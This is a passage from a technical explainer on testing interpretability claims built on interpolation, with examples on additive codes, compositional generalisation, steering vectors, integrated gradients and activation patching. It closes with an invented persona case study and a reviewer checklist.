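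Whether a code is additive affects what the next layer can easily do with it, because each layer of a typical network begins with a linear map. For the four corner objects, a linear map can compute y exactly from the first and third codes but not from the second. Additivity would be just a matter of labelling if networks could undo any φ without extra computation.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, worked out which geometric properties are preserved under a change of coordinates. They considered two models that generate the same distribution of data, and assumed that the decoders are smooth, that no two latents give the same output, that every small step in latent space changes the output, and that both models can produce the same set of outputs. Under these conditions, the pull-back metric is the same in both models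 once we match the latents that produce the same output. Shortest paths, their lengths, angles, volumes and curvature are therefore preserved when measured with this metric. Ordinary straight-line distances are not preserved unless the surface of possible outputs is flat. If they are preserved, the two sets of latents can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection.

They tested this by training 30 models from different random seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. By this measure, shortest-path distances varied less than straight-line distances, both in a model of handwritten digits that satisfied all the assumptions (t = −8.6) and in a VAE of celebrity faces that might not satisfy them (t = −22.3). Yet in their published example from the VAE,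 the images along the two paths look almost the same, so someone judging the paths by eye would have missed the difference.

The facts that do not depend on the choice of latent coordinates describe the outputs a model can produce and how they relate to one another. They can show, for example, that changing the colour and changing the shape alter the image in perpendicular ways, but not that the latents are sums. Syrota and colleagues note that it is hard to split a latent space into independent factors without a preferred coordinate system. A claim that a code is additive therefore applies only to one trained network. To extend it to the architecture or the data, the experimenter should repeat the test on several networks trained from different seeds.

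### When training straightens the lines

Some networks interpolate well because interpolation was part of their training. At each training step, Manifold Mixup mixes the activations of two examples at a random layer in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and trains the network to output their labels in the same proportions. The network is therefore optimised to produce a smooth path between two classes.

This training also changes the activations. The same point may lie halfway between one pair of examples and near one end of the line between another pair, so it can be assigned two different labels. The network can avoid such conflicts by removing variation within each class along directions that lead to other classes. Verma and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network with d classes, the training loss can fall to zero with a linear readout if the layer has at least d − 1 dimensions. If it has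 exactly d − 1, each class collapses to a single point.

"Manifold Mixup: Better Representations by Interpolating Hidden States" measured the spread of each class's activations in a network trained on handwritten digits. It used singular values, which give the amount of variation along successive perpendicular directions. The sum of all but the largest was 78.7 with ordinary training, 66.9 with pixel mixing and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup. Manifold Mixup also reduced one network's classification error on a standard set of small photographs from 4.8% to 3.0%. But because the method trains a network on interpolated activations, a coherent path between classes is poor evidence of how the network would have represented them without it.

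Training for perfect straight lines can even rule out the additive structure that people often infer from them. Suppose the four classes are red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, each with its own label. The training target midway between a red circle and a blue square is half of each of those labels, and the target midway between a red square and a blue circle is half of each of the other two. An additive code would give both midpoints the same activations, so a network with such a code can't meet both targets. With separate labels for colour and shape, the two targets would be the same and there would be no conflict.

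### Swapping one factor

A direct test of composition compares the effect of the same change in different inputs. After recording activations for the four coloured shapes, one can subtract the red circle's activation from the blue circle's, and the red square's from the blue square's. In an additive code the two differences are equal, which is the equal-midpoint identity rearranged.

Both the direction and the length of the differences matter. In the code (x, y(1 + x)), the circle-to-square differences for red and blue have a cosine similarity of 1, although one is twice as long as the other.

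Averages over a finite number of inputs contain some error, so the midpoints won't coincide exactly even in an additive code. If each of the four averages has a typical error of length s, the two midpoints in an additive code will be about s apart. One can estimate s by splitting the inputs behind one average into random halves, averaging each half, and taking half the distance between those two averages.

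Comparing different pairings of the same four activations also provides a control. The activations can form two pairs in three ways, and an additive code predicts equal midpoints only when opposite corners are paired. If the four vectors are unrelated and equally far apart, as in the local code, the distance between midpoints is the same for all three pairings. A small distance for the diagonals is therefore little evidence of an additive code unless the other two distances are much larger.

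One can also test whether later layers use the difference between the activations for a blue square and a red square. If adding this difference to the activation for a red circle makes the network respond as it would to a blue circle, not a blue square, that is stronger evidence of composition than a smooth interpolation path. The test may still succeed if the four activations form only an approximate parallelogram.

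### Fitting one vector per factor value

With more values or factors, it is easier to fit all the vectors at once. If each combination occurs equally often, one can estimate the vector uᵢ(v) for value v of factor i by averaging the activations of all combinations that have this value and subtracting the overall average h̄. The fit is then

R² = 1 − Σ ‖h(c) − h̄ − Σᵢ uᵢ(cᵢ)‖² / Σ ‖h(c) − h̄‖²

where the outer sums run over all combinations c. An exactly additive code gives 1.

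R² can be high by chance in small sets. Unrelated vectors have an expected R² of about

[(n₁ − 1) + … + (nₖ − 1)] / (N − 1)

where nᵢ is the number of values of factor i and N is the number of combinations. This is 0.67 for two colours and two shapes, 0.40 for four of each, and 0.03 for three factors with ten values each. The local code, which has no reusable parts, scores exactly 0.67 in the smallest case, while the code (x, y(1 + x)) scores 0.93. With only four combinations, the sum in the numerator is simply the squared distance between the two midpoints, so it is better to report that distance directly.

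Leaving some combinations out of the fit and then predicting them removes the advantage of chance. In an additive code, the activation for a blue circle equals the activation for a red circle plus that for a blue square minus that for a red square. In the local code, this prediction is off by a distance of 2, which is more than the distance between any two objects (1.41).

### Holding out combinations

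A combination left out of the fit may still have been in the network's training data. Given Montero and colleagues' results with VAEs, a claim that a code extends to new combinations needs to be tested on at least some combinations the network has never seen.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) presents a test of whether image classifiers can recognise familiar values in new combinations. Two factors each have n values, and each value appears in k combinations during training. With n = 10 and k = 2, the network trains on 20 combinations and has to recognise both factors in the other 80. Such gaps are normal in practice, since even a dataset of 400 million captioned web images lacks most pairings of common adjectives and nouns.

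Adding more images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on the unseen combinations, but adding more values and combinations did. Additive codes appeared only when the training data was very diverse. At intermediate diversity, the networks could distinguish the values but didn't represent them additively. The tests favored the networks because the researchers selected the version of each with the highest accuracy on the unseen combinations.

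They also proved that an additive code needs only two combinations per value to generalise perfectly. For example, a network that has seen a red square, a blue square and a blue triangle can obtain the red triangle, the fourth corner of the parallelogram, by addition and subtraction. Repeating this step gives every other combination, provided the combinations it has seen link all the values together.

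### When generalisation requires an additive code

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues asked the reverse question. If a network does handle unseen combinations, must its code be additive? They considered a fixed encoder with a trainable linear readout for each factor, and set three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, some region of activation space makes the readouts output that combination.
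- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every input.

The theorem covers factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For k factors, the permitted subsets can be all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or sets of k + 1, with one starting combination and k others that each change a different factor. With three factors, this means any five of the eight combinations, or four chosen in the second way. If all three requirements hold, the code must be additive, and changes in different factors must be at right angles to each other.

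The proof relies on the fact that, when a linear boundary can separate two values, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin around the nearest examples. Stability implies that every example lies exactly on the edge of this margin, so changing an object's shape never changes its score for colour. Stability also makes the colour boundary perpendicular to the segment between any two objects that differ only in colour. All such segments then have the same direction and length, which is the condition for an additive code. A change of shape must also be at right angles to a change of colour, because it leaves the colour score the same.

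Conversely, under the same conditions, an additive code with perpendicular factors is enough for this kind of generalisation. The theorem concerns linear classification, so it is consistent with the results for Montero and colleagues' decoder, which had to generate images and failed on new combinations even though its input was perfectly additive.

Stability is the most demanding assumption. The paper shows that without it, readouts can classify every combination correctly from a code that isn't additive. For example, two families of lines can divide a plane into one cell per combination, with cells of very different shapes and sizes. Correct answers on unseen combinations therefore aren't enough to show that the code is additive. Real readouts will probably satisfy stability only approximately. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readout is retrained on different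 subsets, but in practice the encoder learns from one dataset.

To see how close existing models come, the researchers measured R² in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image encoders, using three datasets with known factors. They first projected the activations onto the directions that linear probes use, then rescaled them so that a few high-variance directions couldn't dominate the result. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and every model beat the random baseline, which scored between 0.12 and 0.42. So roughly half of the variation along these directions is additive. Part of the reason the baseline is far from zero may be that factors that control different pixels are already additive in the image itself.

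They then trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² tended to be more accurate on the unseen combinations, and a CLIP model with random weights scored low on both measures. The pattern held for many other training fractions. It fits the theorem, but it is a correlation across models, and better-trained encoders may score higher on both for other reasons. The measures aren't fully independent either, because R² uses the directions of the probes.

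The prediction that directions for different factors would be perpendicular was also partly correct. Their average similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 is exactly perpendicular, compared with about 0.54 for directions within the same factor. The untrained encoder also had more similar directions within factors than between them, so this difference is not evidence of learning. However, its similarity between factors was 0.32, and the drop from that level may be evidence of learning.

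### Predicting a phrase from its parts

In language, which has no fixed grid of factors, one can test whether a phrase's vector can be predicted from the vectors of its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from an English corpus annotated with grammatical structure and split each in two, such as "green eggs" and "and ham". They ran the whole phrase and each part separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, then tried to predict the phrase's vector from the other two. The best method overall was a weighted sum of the two parts' vectors plus a constant vector.

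The predictions had cosine similarities above 0.99 in several cases, but all the vectors from such a model point in similar directions, so even a poor prediction scores well. To correct for this, the researchers divided each prediction's distance from the true phrase by its distance from a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is no better than chance. In the table, "summary token" is the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and "average" is the average over all tokens.

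| Model and vector | Left part alone | Right part alone | Plain sum | Weighted sum plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, summary token | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BERT, average | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, average | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

For BERT, copying the right-hand part works about as well as combining both parts. One likely reason is that the left part is often a single word such as "of" or "he", while the right part contains nearly everything else. Averaging over tokens also builds in some additivity, since a phrase's average would be a weighted average of its parts' averages if context didn't change the token representations. The gain over copying is the better measure of whether both parts contribute, and it is larger for GPT-2 than for BERT.

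The vectors of phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts, such as "gravy train", should be harder to predict. Liu and Neubig asked three people to rate about 1,000 idioms and ordinary phrases with matching grammar and similar frequency. Across eight combinations of model and vector, the correlation between these ratings and prediction accuracy ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. A predictable vector is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the meaning of a phrase as the sum of its parts.

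Even when a representation contains the right information, the model may not use it. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether models understand, for example, that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not. Measures based on the models' internal vectors always beat a random baseline, but performance on the tasks varied widely. On a task about whether adding an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence, one version of LLaMA 2 scored 78 before instruction tuning and 18 after. They point out that probing can't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Probing also doesn't test additivity, since a linear probe can succeed on a local code.

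### Putting sums and differences into words

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) tests vector arithmetic using pairs of networks. In each pair, one network generates a text description of an activation, and the other predicts the activation from that description. The networks were trained only on single activations, never on sums or differences.

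The researchers ran four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the words of 573 pairs, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense. They combined activations from two pairs with the same relation, as in king − man + woman, and had the first network describe the result. When the activations came from the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the target, here "queen". The subtracted word almost never appeared, while the two added words appeared in 27 to 34% and 45 to 78% of the descriptions.

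Descriptions that mentioned neither added word named the target even more often, in 91 to 95% of cases. This suggests that the describing network was not reaching the target by first naming an added word and then moving to a related one. To test whether the target came from "woman" alone, the researchers kept only the analogies in which that activation by itself never led to the target. The combination still did in 77 to 82% of descriptions.

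The result depended on the token position. At one of the formatting tokens after the word, no model produced any of the four words. At the last formatting token, the target reappeared only in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where 87% of the descriptions named it.

This is good evidence that directions in these models combine as an additive code predicts, at least at the position of the word. But the test is lenient, because the describing network receives only the vector's direction, and many nearby vectors could lead to the same word. That network is also a language model, so it might detect the terms of an analogy in the vector and complete it itself. Measuring the distance between the combined vector and the target word's own activation would avoid both problems.

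### Which result supports which conclusion

| Test and result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| An untrained copy gives an equally smooth path | The smoothness comes from the architecture |
| Random endpoints with the same lengths and angle give the same curve | The later layers produce the curve between any two vectors |
| A blend of pixels or output probabilities scores as well as the path | The path is not evidence about the activations |
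| The straight line fails, but a curve passes through values left out of its fit | The representation is curved; it may or may not be compositional |
| The diagonals' midpoints coincide within error, and the other two pairings' midpoints don't | The code is additive for these values of the two factors |
| The diagonals' midpoints differ by more than the error | The code is not a plain sum, though it may still bind reusable parts in another way |
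| Fitted vectors predict the activations of combinations left out of the fit | The code is additive across the tested set |
| They also predict combinations missing from the network's training | The additive code extends to new combinations |
| Adding one factor's difference vector changes only that factor in the output | The later layers use that factor as a reusable part |
| A linear readout recognises unseen combinations | The factors are linearly readable; an additive code follows only with further conditions such as stability |
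| Both parts together predict a phrase's vector better than either alone | The phrase's vector depends on both parts in a regular way |
| A description of a sum or difference names the expected word | The combined vector points roughly where an additive code predicts |

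## Judging interpretability claims that rest on interpolation

Researchers also use paths between activations, or between inputs, to support claims that aren't about compositionality. The four common claims are that a model hasn't memorised its training data, that a concept is a direction with an adjustable strength, that particular input features produced an output, and that an internal component causes a behaviour.

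### Smooth paths and memorisation

Hyland and colleagues expected a memorising model to switch abruptly between stored examples, so a gradual path seems to be evidence against memorisation. The argument is strongest when the path passes through many valid images that resemble no training example, because a pure lookup table couldn't produce them.

Privacy concerns usually involve a model that generalises well but also copies a few of its training examples, rather than a pure lookup table. Suppose 0.1% of a generator's latents produce near-copies of training records. Someone who inspects 1,000 independent outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no copies, and wouldn't recognise one without searching the training data. A row of 50 interpolated images tests even less, because it contains fewer outputs and neighbouring points on a path aren't independent.

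An abrupt switch during interpolation isn't a sign that the model memorised either endpoint, because trained language models have plateaus and jumps between ordinary prompts. Memorisation also doesn't always produce an abrupt switch, since a VAE that has memorised two images can cross-fade between them.

A better test is to find the nearest training example to each generated output, then do the same for real examples that were not in the training data. If the generated outputs are much closer to the training data than the unseen examples are, the model is copying. Finding rare copies requires a deliberate search, starting with the examples the model is most likely to have stored, such as those that occur many times in the training data.

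### Steering strength as a dial

In many steering experiments, a behaviour becomes more common as the steering strength increases. Researchers often conclude from this that the concept is a direction in activation space and that changing the strength gradually changes how much the model expresses it.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives good evidence that steering along a direction can change a model's behavior by degrees. It fitted a linear probe to distinguish messages that ask for an evaluation from messages that only seek recognition, then added the probe's direction at layer 30 of Qwen-3B. Across 60 recognition-seeking messages, the share of replies that respected this wish rose from 65% without steering to 82% at strength 0.5 and 98% at strength 1. At strength 1.5 the text became incoherent, and the paper excluded those results.

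Equal increases in steering strength don't change an activation by equal amounts. Here, a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as an average activation. If that vector is perpendicular to an activation of average length, strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 rotate the activation by 27, 45 and 56 degrees and lengthen it by 12%, 41% and 80%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separated the effects of angle and length in seven models. Probes could read the concepts almost as well after every activation was rescaled to the same length, and were near chance when given only the length. But changing the length at a fixed angle could badly damage the model's text prediction. A single steering coefficient therefore changes both the concept and the stability of the output.

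A smooth response also has a simpler explanation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which one linear map turns the activation into token scores. Adding αv then changes each score in proportion to α, so the probability of token z becomes proportional to

p(z) exp(αM(z))

Here p(z) is the original probability, and M(z) measures how much likelier the token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the concept is joy and there are only three possible next words:

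| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | under 1% | over 99% |

The total for joyful words follows an S-shaped curve, while "happy" rises and then falls. Any vector that changed the scores in the same way would produce these curves, so they don't show that mildly joyful texts have activations partway along v.

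In eleven real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the presence of a concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α increased, with some exceptions in which punctuation dominated the output. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect at first grew with the square of α. At very large strengths, the final normalisation leaves only the steering vector's direction, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

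Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute the decline to activations leaving the representation manifold. They steered layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, using matched pairs of answers, one with the target trait and one without. *Preference* is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. It rose in proportion to the strength m at first, then changed course and flattened. *Utility* is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers and not something else. It peaked near m = 0 and declined in both directions. They modelled the two as

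preference = (am + c) D(m) + b

utility = c′ D(m) + b′

with a decay factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold again, and L and p control how fast the model's performance decays beyond it. For steering vectors, the fitted curves had an R² of 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility.

These fits describe the decay well but give little evidence about its cause. Xu and colleagues fitted D to the same outputs it is meant to explain, rather than deriving it from a measured distance to natural activations. They let m₀, L and p differ between positive and negative strengths, so the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers. The final normalisation would also flatten both curves at large strengths, with or without a manifold. It would be more convincing to measure how far each steered activation is from its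 nearest natural neighbours and check whether this distance predicts the decline better than m does.

Average curves also hide failures on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and attitudes. For each dataset, they made a steering vector by averaging the differences between layer 13 activations for 250 pairs of answers, then applied it to 500 new questions. The average effect was positive, but steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

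Two geometric measurements predicted which datasets would work. The first is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. It would be 1 in an additive code, although it ignores differences in length. The second measurement is how well the steering direction separates the activations for the two kinds of answer:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along that direction. Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger effects and fewer reversals. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found a similar pattern between layers, with strong steering more common at layers where the differences agreed in direction.

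Braun's follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), shows why a successful probe isn't enough. In a dataset that was hard to steer, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering direction, yet another linear direction separated them completely. A linear probe could therefore read the information, but adding the average difference between the groups didn't reliably change it. The steering direction also isn't unique. Vectors computed from the same questions with different prompt formats performed about equally well, despite cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

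The direction may not represent the concept it is named after. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built a vector to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B, but the vector favoured whichever answer was already likelier before steering, even if it was wrong. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best direction differs between regions of activation space, which is a reason to steer along a curve. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested vectors for 53 mathematical concepts and found that 48 moved their own concept the right way in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 36 did in a 7-billion-parameter one.

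A study claiming that movement along a vector controls how strongly a concept is expressed should report the effect on each input, include the steering strengths at which the text broke down, and compare the vector with random vectors of the same length. It should also include texts that express the concept to different degrees. If the representation encodes the concept's strength, the activations for these texts should fall in the right order along the vector without any steering.

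### Adding up gradients along a straight path

*Integrated gradients* is a method for dividing a model's output among its input features, such as pixels. It starts from a baseline input b, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The credit for feature i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

where f is the output to be explained, such as a classifier's score for "dog". The gradient says how sensitive the score is to a pixel at each step, and the integral adds up these sensitivities along the way. The credits always sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called *completeness*. A gradient at x alone doesn't have it, and can be zero for an important pixel if the score has already levelled off.

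Completeness holds for any path between the same two endpoints, so it can't justify choosing the straight one. For f = x₁ + x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature a credit of 1. For f = x₁x₂, the straight path gives each feature ½, but a path that changes x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. The path matters only when one feature's effect depends on the value of another, which is nearly always the case in a deep network.

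The baseline also affects the result, because a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and so gets no credit. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, show a photograph of black jets in which the method gives the jets almost no credit. They replace the straight line with a shortest path under the classifier's pull-back metric. This path avoids regions where the output changes quickly. On a toy task with two crescent-shaped classes, straight-line credits varied widely between points that the network treated alike, and the curved path largely removed this variation. The curved path also scored better than existing methods on a standard set of photographs.

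Their theoretical argument is weaker. They want the absolute values of the credits to add up to |f(x) − f(b)|, so that large positive and negative credits can't cancel, and they present a proof that shortest paths guarantee this. The function f = 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives credits of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, although the output changes by only 1.

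Improvements attributed to curved paths may also come from a change of baseline. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined attribution methods that follow a generative model's path from noise to the image, which changes both the starting point and the shape of the path. To separate the two effects, they kept the endpoints and straightened the path, using three image datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures. With a diffusion model, the straight path was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a flow-matching model, whose paths are already straighter, it was better in 10 and worse in 13.

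The choice of baseline had a clearer effect. In the table, "deletion" measures how much of the classifier's confidence remains as one removes the pixels given the most credit, and "insertion" measures how much returns as one adds them.

| Baseline and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Noise from the diffusion model, curved | 0.156 | 0.320 |
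| Noise from the flow-matching model, curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 random noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Kavak and Wachinger didn't test Salek and Enguehard's shortest paths, so the dispute isn't settled. An obvious next experiment would compare straight and shortest paths from the same noise baselines. A noise baseline already lets black pixels receive credit, so it might remove much of the shortest path's advantage.

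Researchers also use interpolation to find which of a language model's components matter for a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) interpolates between the token embeddings of two prompts and averages the gradients at the interpolated points, because a single gradient can be near zero even for an important component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a component's score as the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by this average gradient.

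Plateaus could make such averages unreliable. In the earlier example with 20 layers, most of the change occurs within 3% of the path. Five evenly spaced points would have only about a 15% chance of landing in that stretch, and the gradients outside it would all be small. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses gradients to adjust the path and avoid these flat regions. For integrated gradients on the input, completeness provides a simple check. If the credits don't add up to the difference in output, the experimenter needs more points. A convincing attribution should also stay similar when the baseline changes, and removing the highest-credited features should change the output more than removing random ones.

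### Activations that no input would produce

To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers overwrite its activation and see whether the behaviour changes. If the new value is a mixture, a steered vector or noise, it may be one that no natural input produces. The later layers may then respond in a way they never do in ordinary use. For example, suppose a neuron outputs u − 10 when u is above 10, and zero otherwise, but u stays between 0 and 5 on every natural input. Setting u to 12 changes the output, although the neuron outputs zero on every natural input.

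Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) take replacement activations from real alternative inputs in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They cite several studies that favour this approach because each component then receives only values it would actually take. The choice of alternative still affects what the experiment tests. One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the alternative prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model ranks "Mary" above the random name, not whether it produces "Mary" in the first place. A value from a real input may also not fit the original prompt's context.

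Unnatural interventions can be useful too. If every circle in the training data is red, only an unnatural combination can show whether the later layers respond to colour and shape separately. Heimersheim and Mendel could show that plateaus are specific to real activations only because they also tested artificial ones for comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. An explanation that fails on unusual inputs would be incomplete by this standard, though some activations may be impossible to produce with any input.

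The two positions mostly concern different claims. Testing an unnatural activation can show what the later layers would do with that vector. To show that the model relies on a component in ordinary use, the experimenter needs to find an effect within the natural range of values and reproduce it with activations from real inputs. In the example above, moving u from 1 to 4 would have no effect, which would reveal the mistake.

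### A worked case: two personas

The following example is invented, but its design is typical. A team instructs a chat model to be either a cheerful tour guide or a stern customs officer, and asks it 200 travel questions in each role. The team averages the layer 16 activations at the last prompt token for each role and interpolates between the two averages. Another model rates the sternness of the replies from 0 to 100. The average rating rises steadily from 10 to 90 as the interpolation moves from guide to officer, and the team concludes that the model has a continuous space of personalities, built from adjustable traits.

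A reviewer asks for the individual replies and scores them on all four criteria. Both personas answer factual questions correctly.

| t | Coherent replies | Average sternness | Replies of medium sternness (35–65) | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10 | 2% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 28 | 6% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 49 | 8% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 97% | 71 | 7% | 88% |
| 1 | 99% | 90 | 3% | 94% |

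The replies are valid, and the average changes gradually, with a smoothness score of 0.96. But only 8% of the replies at the midpoint are moderately stern. Nearly all the others are clearly cheerful or clearly stern, so the path fails on betweenness. It also fails to preserve the shared factor, because accuracy falls by about 20 percentage points.

The controls show that complete replacement works, since the text at t = 1 is as stern as in an ordinary run with the officer's instructions. An untrained copy of the model produces gibberish at every step. Randomly rotated endpoints give mostly incoherent text, so the later layers don't produce this path between just any two vectors.

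For the decisive control, the reviewer blends the outputs, taking each ordinary reply from the officer with probability t and from the guide otherwise. Average sternness is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, almost the same as along the interpolation path, and accuracy stays near 95%. Choosing at random between two fixed personas would therefore produce the team's smooth curve, so the curve isn't evidence of intermediate personalities.

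To test the claim about traits, the reviewer adds a stern guide and a cheerful officer to the original cheerful guide and stern officer, so that every combination of tone and job is covered. If the code is additive, the midpoint of the original pair should coincide with the midpoint of the new pair. The two midpoints are 0.9 apart, and sampling error alone would put them about 0.8 apart. The other two ways of pairing the four activations give midpoints that are 6.1 and 8.4 apart. For these four personas, tone and job are additive within measurement error.

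The reviewer then subtracts the cheerful guide's activation from the stern guide's and adds the difference to the activation of a cheerful librarian, a persona not used to compute the difference. Average sternness rises from 11 to 79, though the reply becomes less stern on 6% of the questions. The replies mention library work as often as before, and their accuracy hardly changes. When the reviewer adds only half the difference, the replies are again a mixture of cheerful and stern, with few in between.

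The report's conclusion was therefore partly right. The model seems to represent tone as a reusable part, at least at this layer and position, and the later layers use it in a new combination. But the smooth path didn't show this, and tone isn't continuously adjustable here. The revised claim would still have to be tested with more values of each factor and on a second model before it could be applied to personas in general.

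### A checklist

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. For claims based on interpolation, a reader or reviewer can ask:

1. Is the claim about the outputs, the arrangement of the activations, or what the model does in ordinary use?
2. Did the researchers state in advance which result would count against it?
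3. Do the endpoints differ only in the factor that the claim names?
4. Are there results for individual outputs as well as averages, including how many moved the wrong way?
5. Are validity, gradualness, betweenness and the preservation of shared factors scored separately?
6. Does the path do better than random endpoints and a simple blend of the endpoint outputs?
7. Does the effect appear at values that natural inputs produce, and which steering strengths are missing from the results?
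8. For an attribution, do the credits add up, and do they survive a change of baseline?
9. Does swapping one factor work in a combination that the researchers didn't use to compute the swap?
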